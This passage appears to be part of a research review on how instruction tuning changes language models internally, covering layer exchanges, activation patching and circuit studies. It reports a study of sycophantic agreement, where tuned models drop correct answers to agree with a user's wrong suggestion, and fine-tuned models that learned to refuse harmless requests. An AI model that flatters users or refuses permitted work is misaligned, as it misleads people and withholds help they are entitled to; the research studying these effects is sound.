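In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou calculated this divergence for every layer of six base models and their tuned versions: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The measure compares each model with its own final prediction, so the base and tuned models don't have to predict the same token. In all six pairs, the tuned model approached its final prediction later in the network than the base model did.

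To control for confidence, Zhou matched predictions from the base and tuned models that had similar final confidence, entropy (the spread of probability over tokens) and margin between the top two tokens. Zhou found matches for at least 80% of the predictions. Even after matching, the tuned models were further from their final predictions in the late layers than the base models were, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. Greater final confidence therefore can't explain the whole difference, and neither can a fault in one lens unless the other has a similar fault.

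Two other measures don't use the final prediction. In the tuned models, predictions changed more from one late layer to the next, and the top token changed about 0.2 times more often in the remaining layers.

The result does depend on the input, however. Zhou gave both models the same text to process, written either by the tuned model or by the base model. The table shows how much larger the tuned models' late divergence was than the base models', in nats, in the four pairs tested this way:

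| Text written by | Final predictions matched | With chat template | Without chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | No | 1.181 | 0.549 |
| Tuned model | Yes | 0.548 | 0.202 |
| Base model | No | 0.610 | 0.429 |
| Base model | Yes | 0.025 | 0.012 |

The first row includes the template effect mentioned earlier, which accounts for 0.632 of the 1.181 nats. The last row is a bigger problem, because matching the final predictions eliminated almost the whole difference on text from the base model. The matching was poorer in this test and the estimate is imprecise (0.025, with an interval from −0.183 to 0.233), so it doesn't prove that the effect disappears. But late settling may be largely a feature of how these models process assistant-like text, much as Gemma's late activations differed on instructions but hardly at all on news articles.

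A different method gives some independent evidence that tuned models settle on an answer later, though from only one pair of models and one kind of sentence. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) describes an experiment on sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the model has to work out who is leaving. The experiment replaced activations at one layer at a time with those from another sentence. This influenced the answer most at layers 18 to 20 in the base version of Qwen3 0.6B, and at layer 26 in the tuned version.

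### Exchanging the MLPs

To find out which layers cause the delay, Zhou exchanged MLPs between the two models while both processed the same text. Each exchange covered an early, middle or late group of about 40% of the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the groups were layers 0 to 12, 9 to 21 and 19 to 31. Zhou left the attention heads in place and measured the change in the divergence over the last 20% of layers, averaged over five model pairs. The average excludes DeepSeek because it sends each token through only some of its MLPs.

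| Exchange | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs put into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs put into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Replacing the base model's late MLPs with the tuned model's made the base model's predictions settle later, and the reverse swap made the tuned model's predictions settle earlier. These directions held in all five base-tuned pairs, but the size of the effects varied a lot. Putting base MLPs into the tuned model changed the divergence by −1.015 in Qwen3 and −0.142 in OLMo 2.

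Late layers are so close to the output that any disturbance there might have a similar effect. Zhou tested this by replacing the change that tuning made with a random one of the same size. The random change shifted the divergence by only 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real one in the same test. The direction of the change must therefore matter, not just its size or position.

This comparison still favors the late group because Zhou measured the effect in the last 20% of layers. In Llama, these are roughly layers 26 to 31, all of which are in the late group. A late exchange changes them directly, while an early one can influence them only through the residual stream. The groups also overlap, so some of the middle group's −0.23 may come from layers it shares with the late group. The late groups fall mostly or entirely within the range that Zhao, Ziser and Cohen called refinement layers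 in Llama 2 7B, but neither study establishes a sharp boundary.

Zhou's follow-up check supports only half of the result. In a new run with 600 prompts, putting base late MLPs into the tuned model reduced the divergence by 0.625 nats, with an interval that excluded zero. Putting tuned late MLPs into the base model increased it by only 0.070, with an interval that included zero (−0.048 to 0.189). Exchanging a group of MLPs just before the late ones also reduced the tuned model's delay, by 0.384.

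So there is good evidence that a tuned model's predictions need its late MLPs in order to settle as late as they do, but much weaker evidence that these MLPs can produce the delay in a base model. This asymmetry would make sense if the late MLPs depended on something that tuning changed in earlier layers.

### Style and knowledge in Gemma

Settling later isn't the same as following instructions. For Gemma 3 4B, Zhou therefore let the tuned model write complete answers with the base model's late MLPs in place and compared them with its ordinary answers:

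| Measure | Tuned model | With base late MLPs | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for assistant style | 4.73 | 3.93 | 225 |
| Compliance with a requested format | 57.4% | 41.2% | 68 |
| MMLU | 51.7% | 48.3% | 60 |
| Reasoning problems | 85.0% | 92.5% | 40 |

In blind comparisons on the style prompts, the judge preferred the ordinary answers 94.7% of the time. Exchanging the early MLPs left the style score at 4.75, so the damage didn't come merely from mixing two models.

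This is some of the best evidence that late layers matter for the behaviour that tuning produces, and it fits the idea that they mainly affect the form of an answer. But the exchange also lowered compliance with requested formats by 16 percentage points. Using the requested format is part of following an instruction, so the late MLPs apparently affect more than tone.

The tests of knowledge and reasoning are too small to show that the exchange left these abilities intact. The MMLU score fell by two questions out of 60, and a score near 50% on a test that size has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so even a ten-point drop could not be detected reliably. A large loss on MMLU is less likely given that exchanging whole blocks of layers in OLMo 2 13B had small effects, though that is a different model.

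Zhou chose Gemma because the late exchanges had large effects there in both directions, so the effects may be smaller in other models. The behavioural results for putting tuned MLPs into base models were also noisier across the five pairs. And since the comparison was with early MLPs, it doesn't show that late MLPs matter more for style than middle ones.

### Late layers on a base model's earlier state

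If the late layers of a tuned model were a self-contained addition, they should work equally well on top of a base model's earlier layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this in five pairs of base and tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth and combined the earlier layers of each with the late layers of each, giving four combinations per pair. This time the exchange covered whole layers, including the attention heads.

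Zhou gave both models the same prompt without a chat template and let each choose its most probable token, one step at a time, until they disagreed. After the cheese instruction, the tuned model might choose "Fromage" where the base model chooses "Translate". If $U$ is the model that supplies the earlier layers and $L$ the model that supplies the late ones, the score for a combination is

$$Y(U, L) = \text{logit of the tuned model's token} - \text{logit of the base model's token}$$

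Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned model's had these effects:

| Earlier layers from | Added to the score | Tuned model's token becomes the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.759 | 22.3% |
| Tuned model | 2.439 | 51.3% |

Each one-logit increase in this score multiplies the odds of the tuned model's token over the base model's by about 2.7. The tuned late layers therefore multiplied the odds by about 2.1 when applied to the base model's earlier state, and by about 11.5 when applied to the tuned model's.

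The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

$$\big[Y(T, T) - Y(T, B)\big] - \big[Y(B, T) - Y(B, B)\big] = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680$$

Here $B$ is the base model and $T$ the tuned one. Of the 2.439 logits that the tuned late layers add, 1.680 (69%) appear only when the earlier layers also come from the tuned model. If the late layers' effect didn't depend on the earlier layers, they would add the same amount with either model's earlier layers, and the interaction would be zero.

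The two invented models from the beginning both give an interaction of zero. In one, tuning changed only layer 5, so the late layers of the base and tuned models are identical, and exchanging them adds nothing in either case. In the other, tuning changed only the last four layers, so the earlier layers are identical, and the late layers must add the same amount in both cases. A positive interaction means that tuning changed both parts of the network and that the late layers act largely on what the earlier layers changed.

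Rearranging the formula shows that tuned earlier layers likewise add 1.680 logits more when the late layers are also tuned. This extra effect depends on both sets of layers being tuned, so it makes little sense to credit it to either set alone.

The interaction was positive in all five pairs wherever the network was split, although its average was smaller with a split at 90% of the depth (0.843) than at 40% (1.667). Zhou also checked whether tuning had merely rotated the activations, which would make the base model's state unusable by the tuned late layers. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's left the interaction almost unchanged (1.609 before and 1.615 after).

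The size of the interaction depends on where it is measured. Zhou measured it where the two models first disagree, and at randomly chosen later disagreements it was only 56% as large. The combined model is also artificial, so its output at one token doesn't show how it would behave over a whole answer.

### When late changes work alone

A large change in the late layers doesn't have to depend on earlier changes. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics problems and solutions. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits when they received the base model's earlier state and 3.275 when they received OpenMath2's own, so they worked just as well without the earlier changes. This is also evidence that tuned late layers don't always fail on a base model's activations just because those are unfamiliar.

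Zhou compared several descendants of the same base model on a common set of 1,400 prompts:

| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tulu, after supervised instruction tuning | 0.458 |
| Meta's own tuned version | 1.570 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 1.732 |
| Tulu, final version | 2.202 |

The three Tulu checkpoints are successive stages of one model. After supervised instruction tuning, the interaction was about a fifth of its final size. The average of 1.680 comes from fully post-trained models, so it may greatly overstate how much late layers depend on earlier ones after supervised instruction tuning alone. However, each checkpoint's predictions differ from the base model's on a different set of tokens, so the increases between checkpoints don't measure exactly what each stage contributed.

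To find out what makes late layers more or less dependent, Zhou trained base models to give answers in plain text, in JSON, in XML or spelled backwards. Zhou asked for the format in ordinary words in half of the training runs, and with invented codes such as "DAX" in the other half. The target answers were identical, and in both kinds of run the models learned to produce the right format at least 99.8% of the time.

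The interaction was larger with the codes in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. One explanation is that a base model already represents what "JSON" means, so tuned late layers can use its existing activations, whereas the meaning of "DAX" is new and earlier layers have to learn to recognise it before late layers can act on it. If so, how much tuning has to change the earlier layers depends partly on how well the base model already represents the instruction's meaning.

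The size of this effect is uncertain. Zhou changed the comparison token after an initial analysis because the original method chose different tokens for the two kinds of prompt. When only the correct token's logit was counted, the difference in Qwen3 was 2.15, with an interval that began just above zero. The interaction itself was negative in five of the six Llama runs, so even a model trained on new codes doesn't necessarily have late layers that work better on its own earlier state.

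### A judgment that earlier layers change

*Represented but misread* reports an exchange between base models and checkpoints that had gone through supervised tuning only. The models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B answered "False" almost every time, even though a simple classifier could read the correct answer from their activations. Supervised tuning largely fixed this in OLMo 2 and completely fixed it in Apertus.

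The score, $d'$, measures how well a model's preference for "True" over "False" separates true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, a negative value means that the order is reversed, and 4.15 is the highest possible value for the 300 pairs of statements in this test. Both models have 32 layers:

| Combination | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All layers from the base model | 0.63 | −0.87 |
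| All layers from the tuned model | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| First 8 base, other 24 tuned | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| First 16 base, other 16 tuned | 0.38 | −0.94 |

The tuned upper half produced no improvement when it followed 16 base layers. The opposite order worked in Apertus, where 12 tuned layers followed by 20 base layers reached 4.15. In OLMo 2, inserting the tuned model's activations after layer 16, at the tokens following the statement, raised the base model's score to 3.26. The base model's late layers could already turn the right input into the right answer, so tuning didn't need to change them for this task, and the important changes were mostly in layers 9 to 16.

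This is a clear counterexample to the idea that the new behaviour always comes from the late layers. It concerns what a sentence means, whereas the Gemma exchange most clearly affected style. Late layers may matter more for style and middle layers for some judgments about meaning, but the two experiments can't confirm this because they used different models and exchanged different components.

Combinations of two models also sometimes behave unlike either model. The OLMo 2 combination with eight base layers scored higher than the tuned model. When Apertus judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, the base model scored 0.43 and the tuned model −0.04, but a combination of eight tuned layers under 24 base layers scored −0.50. Large reversals like those in the table are therefore much better evidence than small differences between combinations.

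The same caution applies to *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), where Chaudhury also concluded that the middle layers matter most. Chaudhury inserted the tuned model's activations into the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, one layer at a time, and measured whether the base model then assigned more probability to answers that people had preferred. The effect was largest around layer 8 of 16 and small near the output. But if the exchange covered every token, inserting the activations after the last layer should give almost exactly the tuned model's result. A small effect there would mean that the two models barely differ on this measure, and that the large effect in the middle comes from mixing them. With only 80 pairs of answers and one pair of models, the study adds little evidence that the middle layers matter most.

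### Changes that begin in the prompt

Changes from tuning can be located by position in the text as well as by layer. Tuning can affect how a model processes the prompt, before it chooses any word of the answer. While a model writes, its attention heads read stored vectors, called keys and values, from all the earlier tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on narrow tasks, then exchanged these vectors between each fine-tuned model and its original.

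The original model generally adopted habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests when it wrote its answer using the fine-tuned model's stored vectors for the prompt, even though its own weights hadn't changed. Giving the fine-tuned model the original's stored vectors mostly removed these habits. So even a habit that looks like a simple choice of output words can depend on how the model processed the prompt. Skills such as extracting information into JSON generally did not transfer to the original model.

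Much of the influence came from the system prompt and the chat template, especially the last token before the answer. These tokens were the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can store a behaviour in the activations at such fixed positions. This might also help explain why the template so strongly affects when tuned models' predictions settle.

The exchange covered all layers at once, so it doesn't show at what depth the change begins. Most of the experiments also used LoRA at a single, low learning rate. With higher rates or full training, the fine-tuned models relied less on the stored vectors, and their changed weights could produce more of the behaviour as the models wrote the answer.

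## Which attention heads, features and circuits instruction tuning changes

Exchanging whole layers shows which layers the new behaviour depends on, but each layer contains many attention heads and thousands of MLP neurons. Some researchers therefore look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. Comparing circuits in base and tuned models can show whether tuning builds new ones or changes how the model uses existing ones. The evidence so far mostly suggests that tuning reuses existing circuits, but it covers only a few narrow behaviours, and the layers that matter differ between them.

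### Attention to instruction words

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models using several methods of explanation. One of them uses gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each output word. In a common version of this approach, the score of input token $n$ for output token $m$ is

$$s_{n,m} = e_n \cdot \frac{\partial\, p(y_m \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{m-1})}{\partial e_n}$$

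where $e_n$ is the vector that the model looks up for the input token. The score approximates how much the probability of the output token would fall if that vector shrank to zero. If a model uses the whole cheese instruction, "French" and "cheese" should both have high scores when it writes "Fromage".

Wu and colleagues report that tuned models identify which part of a prompt is the instruction, and that their answers depend on it throughout. After tuning, attention heads also capture more relationships between instruction verbs, such as "translate", and other words. The MLPs "rotate" knowledge from pretraining towards users' tasks, which suggests that tuning redirects existing knowledge more than it adds to it.

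Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) write in *Rewired or Gated?* that the changes Wu and colleagues found are concentrated in the lower and middle layers. Gao and colleagues found that adding an instruction affected attention more in the deeper layers of tuned models, but they excluded attention to the instruction itself. Both results could be correct. Earlier heads might connect an instruction's verb with its object, which might then change how deeper layers process the rest of the text.

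The first effect counts against the idea that tuned models ignore the instruction once they recognise that a reply is due. But a model could attend strongly to "translate" and overlook a "not" in front of it, so a high score for instruction words isn't evidence that the model has understood the whole instruction. A gradient also measures only the effect of very small changes to the input. Researchers have to change what a component does to find out whether it affects the answer.

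### How activation patching works

The usual method is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on one input and saves an activation, such as the output of one head at the last token. They then run the model on a second input with the saved activation inserted at the same place. If the answer moves towards the one from the first run, the activation carries information that contributes to the difference between the two answers.

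Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the first run's answer minus the logit of the second run's answer. The effect of a patch is then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 in the first run, −2 in the second and 1 after the patch. The effect is 3/6, or 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference. A value of 0 means the patch did not change $\Delta$, and 1 means it restored $\Delta$ to its value in the first run.

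The saved activation can come from the same model on a different prompt, which shows where that model carries a piece of information. It can also come from a different model on the same prompt, so patching between a base model and its tuned version shows where the two models differ.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so patching the stream after layer 16 replaces the combined output of the first 16 layers. If the patch restores the answer, the relevant information may have entered the stream much earlier than layer 16.

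### The same heads in base and tuned models

Pandere and colleagues studied prompts that contradict a fact stored in the model. A typical prompt says that Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball, then begins the same sentence again and stops before the name of the sport. The model can complete the sentence with "basketball", the answer in the prompt, or "soccer", the stored answer. Earlier research had found that a few attention heads in later layers influence which one it writes. Context heads favour the answer in the prompt, memory heads favour the stored answer, and some heads do both.

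They gave the base and tuned versions of three models exactly the same text, without a chat template. In a second test, they expanded the false statement into a short passage with apparent supporting evidence. The table shows how often the models followed the false information:

| Model | Base, one sentence | Tuned, one sentence | Base, passage | Tuned, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
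| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Post-training made the models much less likely to accept a bare false claim but hardly less likely to accept a longer one. The question is whether different heads produce this new behaviour.

Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads in two ways and compared the top ten in the base and tuned versions, using Jaccard similarity. The first ranking estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the two answers. The base and tuned lists shared eight heads for Llama, a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67, and nine for both Qwen and Gemma, a similarity of 0.82. The second ranked heads by how strongly they push towards either answer, with separate lists for context heads and memory heads. Averaged over the two lists, the similarity was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82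 for Gemma.

Pandere and colleagues decided in advance that scores above 0.6 would count as evidence that the model kept its heads, and scores below 0.3 as evidence that it replaced them. They conclude that tuning "gates" the circuit, changing the influence of existing heads, rather than rewiring it. By the second ranking, Qwen's score is only just above 0.6, and its two sets of memory heads shared seven of ten, a score of 0.54, which is below the threshold. They also show that random sets of heads would hardly overlap, but that baseline is easy to beat because the tuned model started from the base model's weights. It would be more useful to measure the overlap between the heads found with two different samples of prompts in the same model, because that would show how many of the differences are noise.

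Removing heads gives stronger evidence of reuse. Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five most important context heads with their average values and measured how much less often the model followed the one-sentence claim:

| Model | Drop in base model | Share of starting rate | Drop in tuned model | Share of starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 points | 46% | 10 points | 38% |
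| Qwen2.5 3B | 41 points | 64% | 12 points | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83 points | 95% | 34 points | 92% |

The drops are smaller in the tuned models but similar as a share of the starting rate, because those models followed the claim less often to begin with. Removing five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by no more than 3 points on average. The tuned models therefore still depend on a few context heads when they do follow the prompt.

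Pandere and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect of six such interventions in each of the six models, and all 36 predictions were correct. They calculated the odds of this as if the predictions were 36 independent coin tosses. But several of the interventions strengthened or weakened the same heads, so the evidence is weaker than those odds imply.

The study is less clear about what changed. For each head, Pandere and colleagues calculated

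$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|}$$

where $c$ and $m$ are the head's push towards the context answer and the memory answer. The score is 1 for a pure context head and −1 for a pure memory head. Only two or three heads in each model changed sides, and the average shift was at most 0.046. In Qwen, it was 0.003 in the direction of context, although the tuned model followed the context much less. This score can't explain the new behaviour, partly because it measures a head's balance and not its strength. If a head pushed half as hard in both directions, $S$ would stay the same.

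The connections between components changed more than the heads did. Of the 50 most important connections, the base and tuned versions shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Whether this counts as rewiring depends on how many connections are compared. The similarity was 0.67 in all three models for the top ten connections, and between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top 1,000. Pandere and colleagues call the results for Qwen and Gemma ambiguous. They mention an earlier study of arithmetic in which fine-tuning also kept the important components but changed the connections. In another study they mention, fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects.

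The heads also stayed at about the same depth. Between 81% and 100% of the shared heads were in the upper half of the network, and the median layer moved from 24 to 22 in Llama, from 32 to 31 in Qwen and not at all in Gemma. Tuning may not have changed those heads' own weights, because a change in an earlier layer could also strengthen or weaken them. That would fit the changes Wu and colleagues found in lower and middle layers.

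All three models are small, and 61% to 70% of the prompts were about athletes and their sports. The behaviour is also a side effect of post-training rather than the ability to follow an instruction. Another circuit might change much more.

### An early signal that redirects the answer

The late position of such heads can give a misleading impression of where a model makes a decision. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied questions that a tuned model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. They used multiple-choice questions from scientific and medical subjects in MMLU and prepared three versions of each:

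- a plain version, which the model answers correctly, for example with (D), helium
- a version in which the user says that they believe the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model agrees
- a version with no opinion in which helium and hydrogen swap letters, so that (B) is now correct

The model changes its answer from (D) to (B) in both altered versions, but for different reasons. With the swapped letters, it still answers correctly.

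In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference between the four answer letters up to layer 16. After that, the probability of the model's eventual answer rose sharply, whether it was right or wrong. On this evidence alone, the user's opinion seems to take effect in the second half of the network.

Chen and colleagues then patched the last token's activations from the plain version into the other two. Patching had almost no effect before layer 17 in the version with swapped letters, but it began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12 in the version with the user's opinion. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model selected a letter. The logit lens didn't show this information because it wasn't yet in a form that the output step could decode.

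Patching individual heads revealed two groups. Heads after layer 16 mattered in both altered versions, and their effects in the two were closely correlated (0.85). They seem to retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. Some earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. When Chen and colleagues disabled a few of these earlier heads, the model largely stopped agreeing with wrong suggestions but still answered most plain questions correctly. The signal was spread over more heads in the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

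The early heads do more than copy a letter. In one test, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same, and some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. A model can therefore rely on different heads under two forms of pressure, even when its behaviour is similar.

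These experiments show how tuned models process an opinion, but they don't show what tuning changed. They also show that late heads can produce a wrong answer because of an earlier signal. A study that used only the logit lens, or only the prompts with swapped letters, would have found the late heads but missed that signal.

Researchers can test whether tuning strengthened such a signal by measuring the same heads in the base model, but the way they choose the heads can bias the result. Suppose 500 heads each have a true effect of 0.10 in both models, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ten heads with the largest measured effects in the tuned model will average about 0.22 in that model, because they include the luckiest measurements, but only about 0.10 in the base model. Tuning will seem to have doubled their effect although it changed nothing.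 Choosing the heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another avoids this bias.

### Reading the text and reading the question

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock obtained more direct evidence of what tuning changed by patching activations between base and tuned models. As described earlier, supervised tuning corrected the models' answers on negated statements through changes in layers 9 to 16. Laubrock's main experiments concern a judgment that tuning made worse.

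Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, local newspaper articles, summaries of textbook chapters, and AI-written counterparts of each. Laubrock also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. Both the models' answers and the probes' predictions are again scored with $d'$, where zero is chance.

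The probes did well, with median scores of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper articles and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered their scores by 0.34 on average. In the two models Laubrock examined most closely, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the decline on the summaries happened during supervised tuning, and later stages added little.

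To locate this decline, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other:

| Combination | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All layers from the base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| All layers from the tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base lower layers, tuned upper layers | 0.59 (first 8 from base) | −0.01 (first 16 from base) |
| Tuned lower layers, base upper layers | −0.50 (first 8 tuned) | −0.48 (first 6 tuned) |

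Six or eight tuned layers at the bottom were enough to lower the score, while the tuned upper layers did not lower it when they followed enough base layers. The third row therefore resembles the base model and the fourth resembles the tuned model, the opposite of what we would expect if the upper layers were responsible.

Some of these combinations scored outside the range of the two original models, so mixing the layers itself affected the scores. As a control, Laubrock made the same exchanges on statements about general facts, where tuning had changed little, and every score stayed within 0.08 of the original models' range. But the models did well on those statements, while the authorship scores were close to chance, where a small disturbance can more easily change the order of the texts. The early layers were also less decisive on the chat messages. Base layers at the bottom removed all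 or most of tuning's effect, but it took 16 tuned layers at the bottom to produce that effect, and eight were not enough.

Laubrock then swapped activations between the base and tuned models at selected words. At layer 16, replacing the tuned Apertus model's activations for the words of a summary with the base model's only changed its score from −0.04 to −0.11. Replacing those for the question after the summary, including the cue to answer, raised the score to 0.41, nearly the base model's level. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. Halfway through the network, the two versions' activations for the summary were therefore nearly interchangeable, but tuning had changed the information that the model carried from the summary into its activations for the question.

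This description fits the middle of the network better than the lower layers. In Apertus, the activations for the text itself accounted for roughly a quarter to a half of the difference in several layers up to layer 12. In OLMo 2, they accounted for none of it at any depth.

Instruction tuning did, however, change how OLMo 2 represented negated statements. Laubrock inserted the tuned model's activations into the base model, only at the statement's words. At layer 12, this transferred 82% of the improvement. The share fell to 33% at layer 16 and to zero from layer 20, by which point the information had moved to the words after the statement. The effect at layer 12 was almost as large (75%) when the statement came before the question, so it didn't depend on the model having already processed the question. In Apertus, inserting activations at the statement's words never transferred more than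 23% of the improvement.

Laubrock concludes that the results partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, because probes trained on one version's activations for the text usually worked on the other version's. But he rejects the idea that tuning affects only the last stages of processing or the format of the answer. There is good evidence against that idea in the two models he examined in most detail, although the layers involved depended on the judgment.

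### Training an answer to use existing information

Laubrock also tested whether the training data decides how a model uses what it already represents. He tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In some runs he added 1,994 questions about whether a news text was written by a person or an AI, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the average $d'$ of the models' answers:

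| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News texts like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on a few correct examples greatly improved the answers on news and summaries but made them worse than chance on chat messages. Probes on the words of the text worked about as well as before, so the training seems to have connected information the model already had to its answer.

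The failure on chat messages supports this explanation. The signs that distinguish AI-written news from human news tend to indicate the opposite in chats. Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the base model and applied it to the 300 chat messages. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the models trained on random labels. The models trained on correct labels had apparently learned to use signs of AI authorship that the base model could already detect, even where those signs were misleading.

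Tuning on random labels also changed the activations at the last token. On the newspaper articles, transferring a probe between the base and tuned models lowered its $d'$ in the upper third of the network by 0.86 when the model was tuned on random labels, compared with 0.22 when it was tuned on conversations alone and 2.09 when it was tuned with correct labels. So the late activations can change noticeably even when a model has learned nothing useful about the question.

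The experiment doesn't explain why post-training made the released models worse at judging authorship. Conversations alone gave a score of −0.06 on the newspaper articles, while the official supervised checkpoint, with all its weights trained on about 940,000 conversations, scored −0.54. A search of those conversations found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. This matches the direction of the two changes but is only a correlation.

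### The layer at which a sentence still affects the answer

One experiment seems to support the view that instruction tuning mainly changes the later layers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared models' answers with what probes could read from their activations, using sentences such as "Anna promised Ben to leave". Asking who is leaving is difficult because the nearest name, Ben, is the wrong answer. The tuned version of Qwen3 0.6B answered only 25% of such questions correctly, while the best probe reached 90%.

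They then patched the activations of both names and the verb from one sentence into another. To measure the benefit, they subtracted the success rate with an unsuitable donor sentence from the rate with a suitable one:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Layer with the largest benefit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
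| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

In the base models, patching worked best at or near the layer where the probe worked best, but in the tuned models it worked best ten layers later. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a delay between encoding the information and being able to use it in the answer.

The ten layers are the distance between two measurements within a tuned model, not how far tuning moved the effect. Only Qwen3 0.6B appears in both tuned and untuned versions, and its best layer for patching moved by six to eight layers. The distance between the two measurements also depends on the choice of probe. For the difficult sentences alone, the best probe in the tuned 0.6B model was at layer 19, which makes the distance seven layers. In the 14B model, the benefit of patching stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 from layer 22 to layer 27, so its peak is poorly defined. Lu and colleagues also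 started patching at the layer where the probe worked best, so they couldn't have found an earlier peak.

The sample was also small, with 24 difficult sentences in three languages. Before any patching, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B answered about 17 of them correctly and the tuned version only six, so there were far fewer errors to correct in the base model. When Lu and colleagues tested the small models' probes on verbs missing from the probes' training data, accuracy fell sharply. The probes may have learned which verbs go with which answer rather than a general representation of who is leaving. At 14 billion parameters, the probe generalised to new verbs, but there was no base model of that size for comparison.

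The delay, if real, is compatible with Laubrock's results. Lu and colleagues patched between sentences, which shows where one model still carries information that affects its answer, while Laubrock patched between models, which shows where their processing differs. The base and tuned models might represent a text the same way in the middle of the network, so swapping those activations would change nothing, yet both might still read from the text in later layers. A change to an early layer's weights could also alter when a later head reads the sentence.

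Lu and colleagues also tried steering the same activations, which means adding a vector to them, here in the direction the probe had found. In the tuned 0.6B model, steering corrected none of the 18 wrong answers at any strength, while patching at layer 26 clearly helped. If they had tried only steering at the probe's best layer, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use this information.

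### Which features are new

A feature is something the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Researchers can compare the base and tuned models' features by training a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that Chopra used. It describes both models' activations with a single list of features, each of which has one direction in the base model and another in the tuned model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the base model, the feature appears to be specific to the tuned model.

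Such results depend on how researchers train the crosscoder. Training keeps only a few features active at a time, usually by penalising activity, so that the description stays simple. The penalty can shrink a weak direction in the base model to zero, which makes a feature that tuning only strengthened look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues address this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Laubrock cites their work as evidence that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at chat-template tokens.

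This fits what Loos and Eberle found when they exchanged stored vectors, which was that the template and system prompt carried much of the fine-tuned behaviour. But Laubrock found a similar pattern without a template, at the question and the word "Answer:". These tokens may matter because they come between the text and the reply, where the model has to work out what the task is.

Laubrock's work on negated statements also shows how a single feature can seem both old and new. A probe trained on negated statements could tell true ones from false ones in both base and tuned models, which suggests that tuning added nothing. Laubrock then trained a probe on simple positive statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones:

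| Model | Base | After supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | 3.05 |

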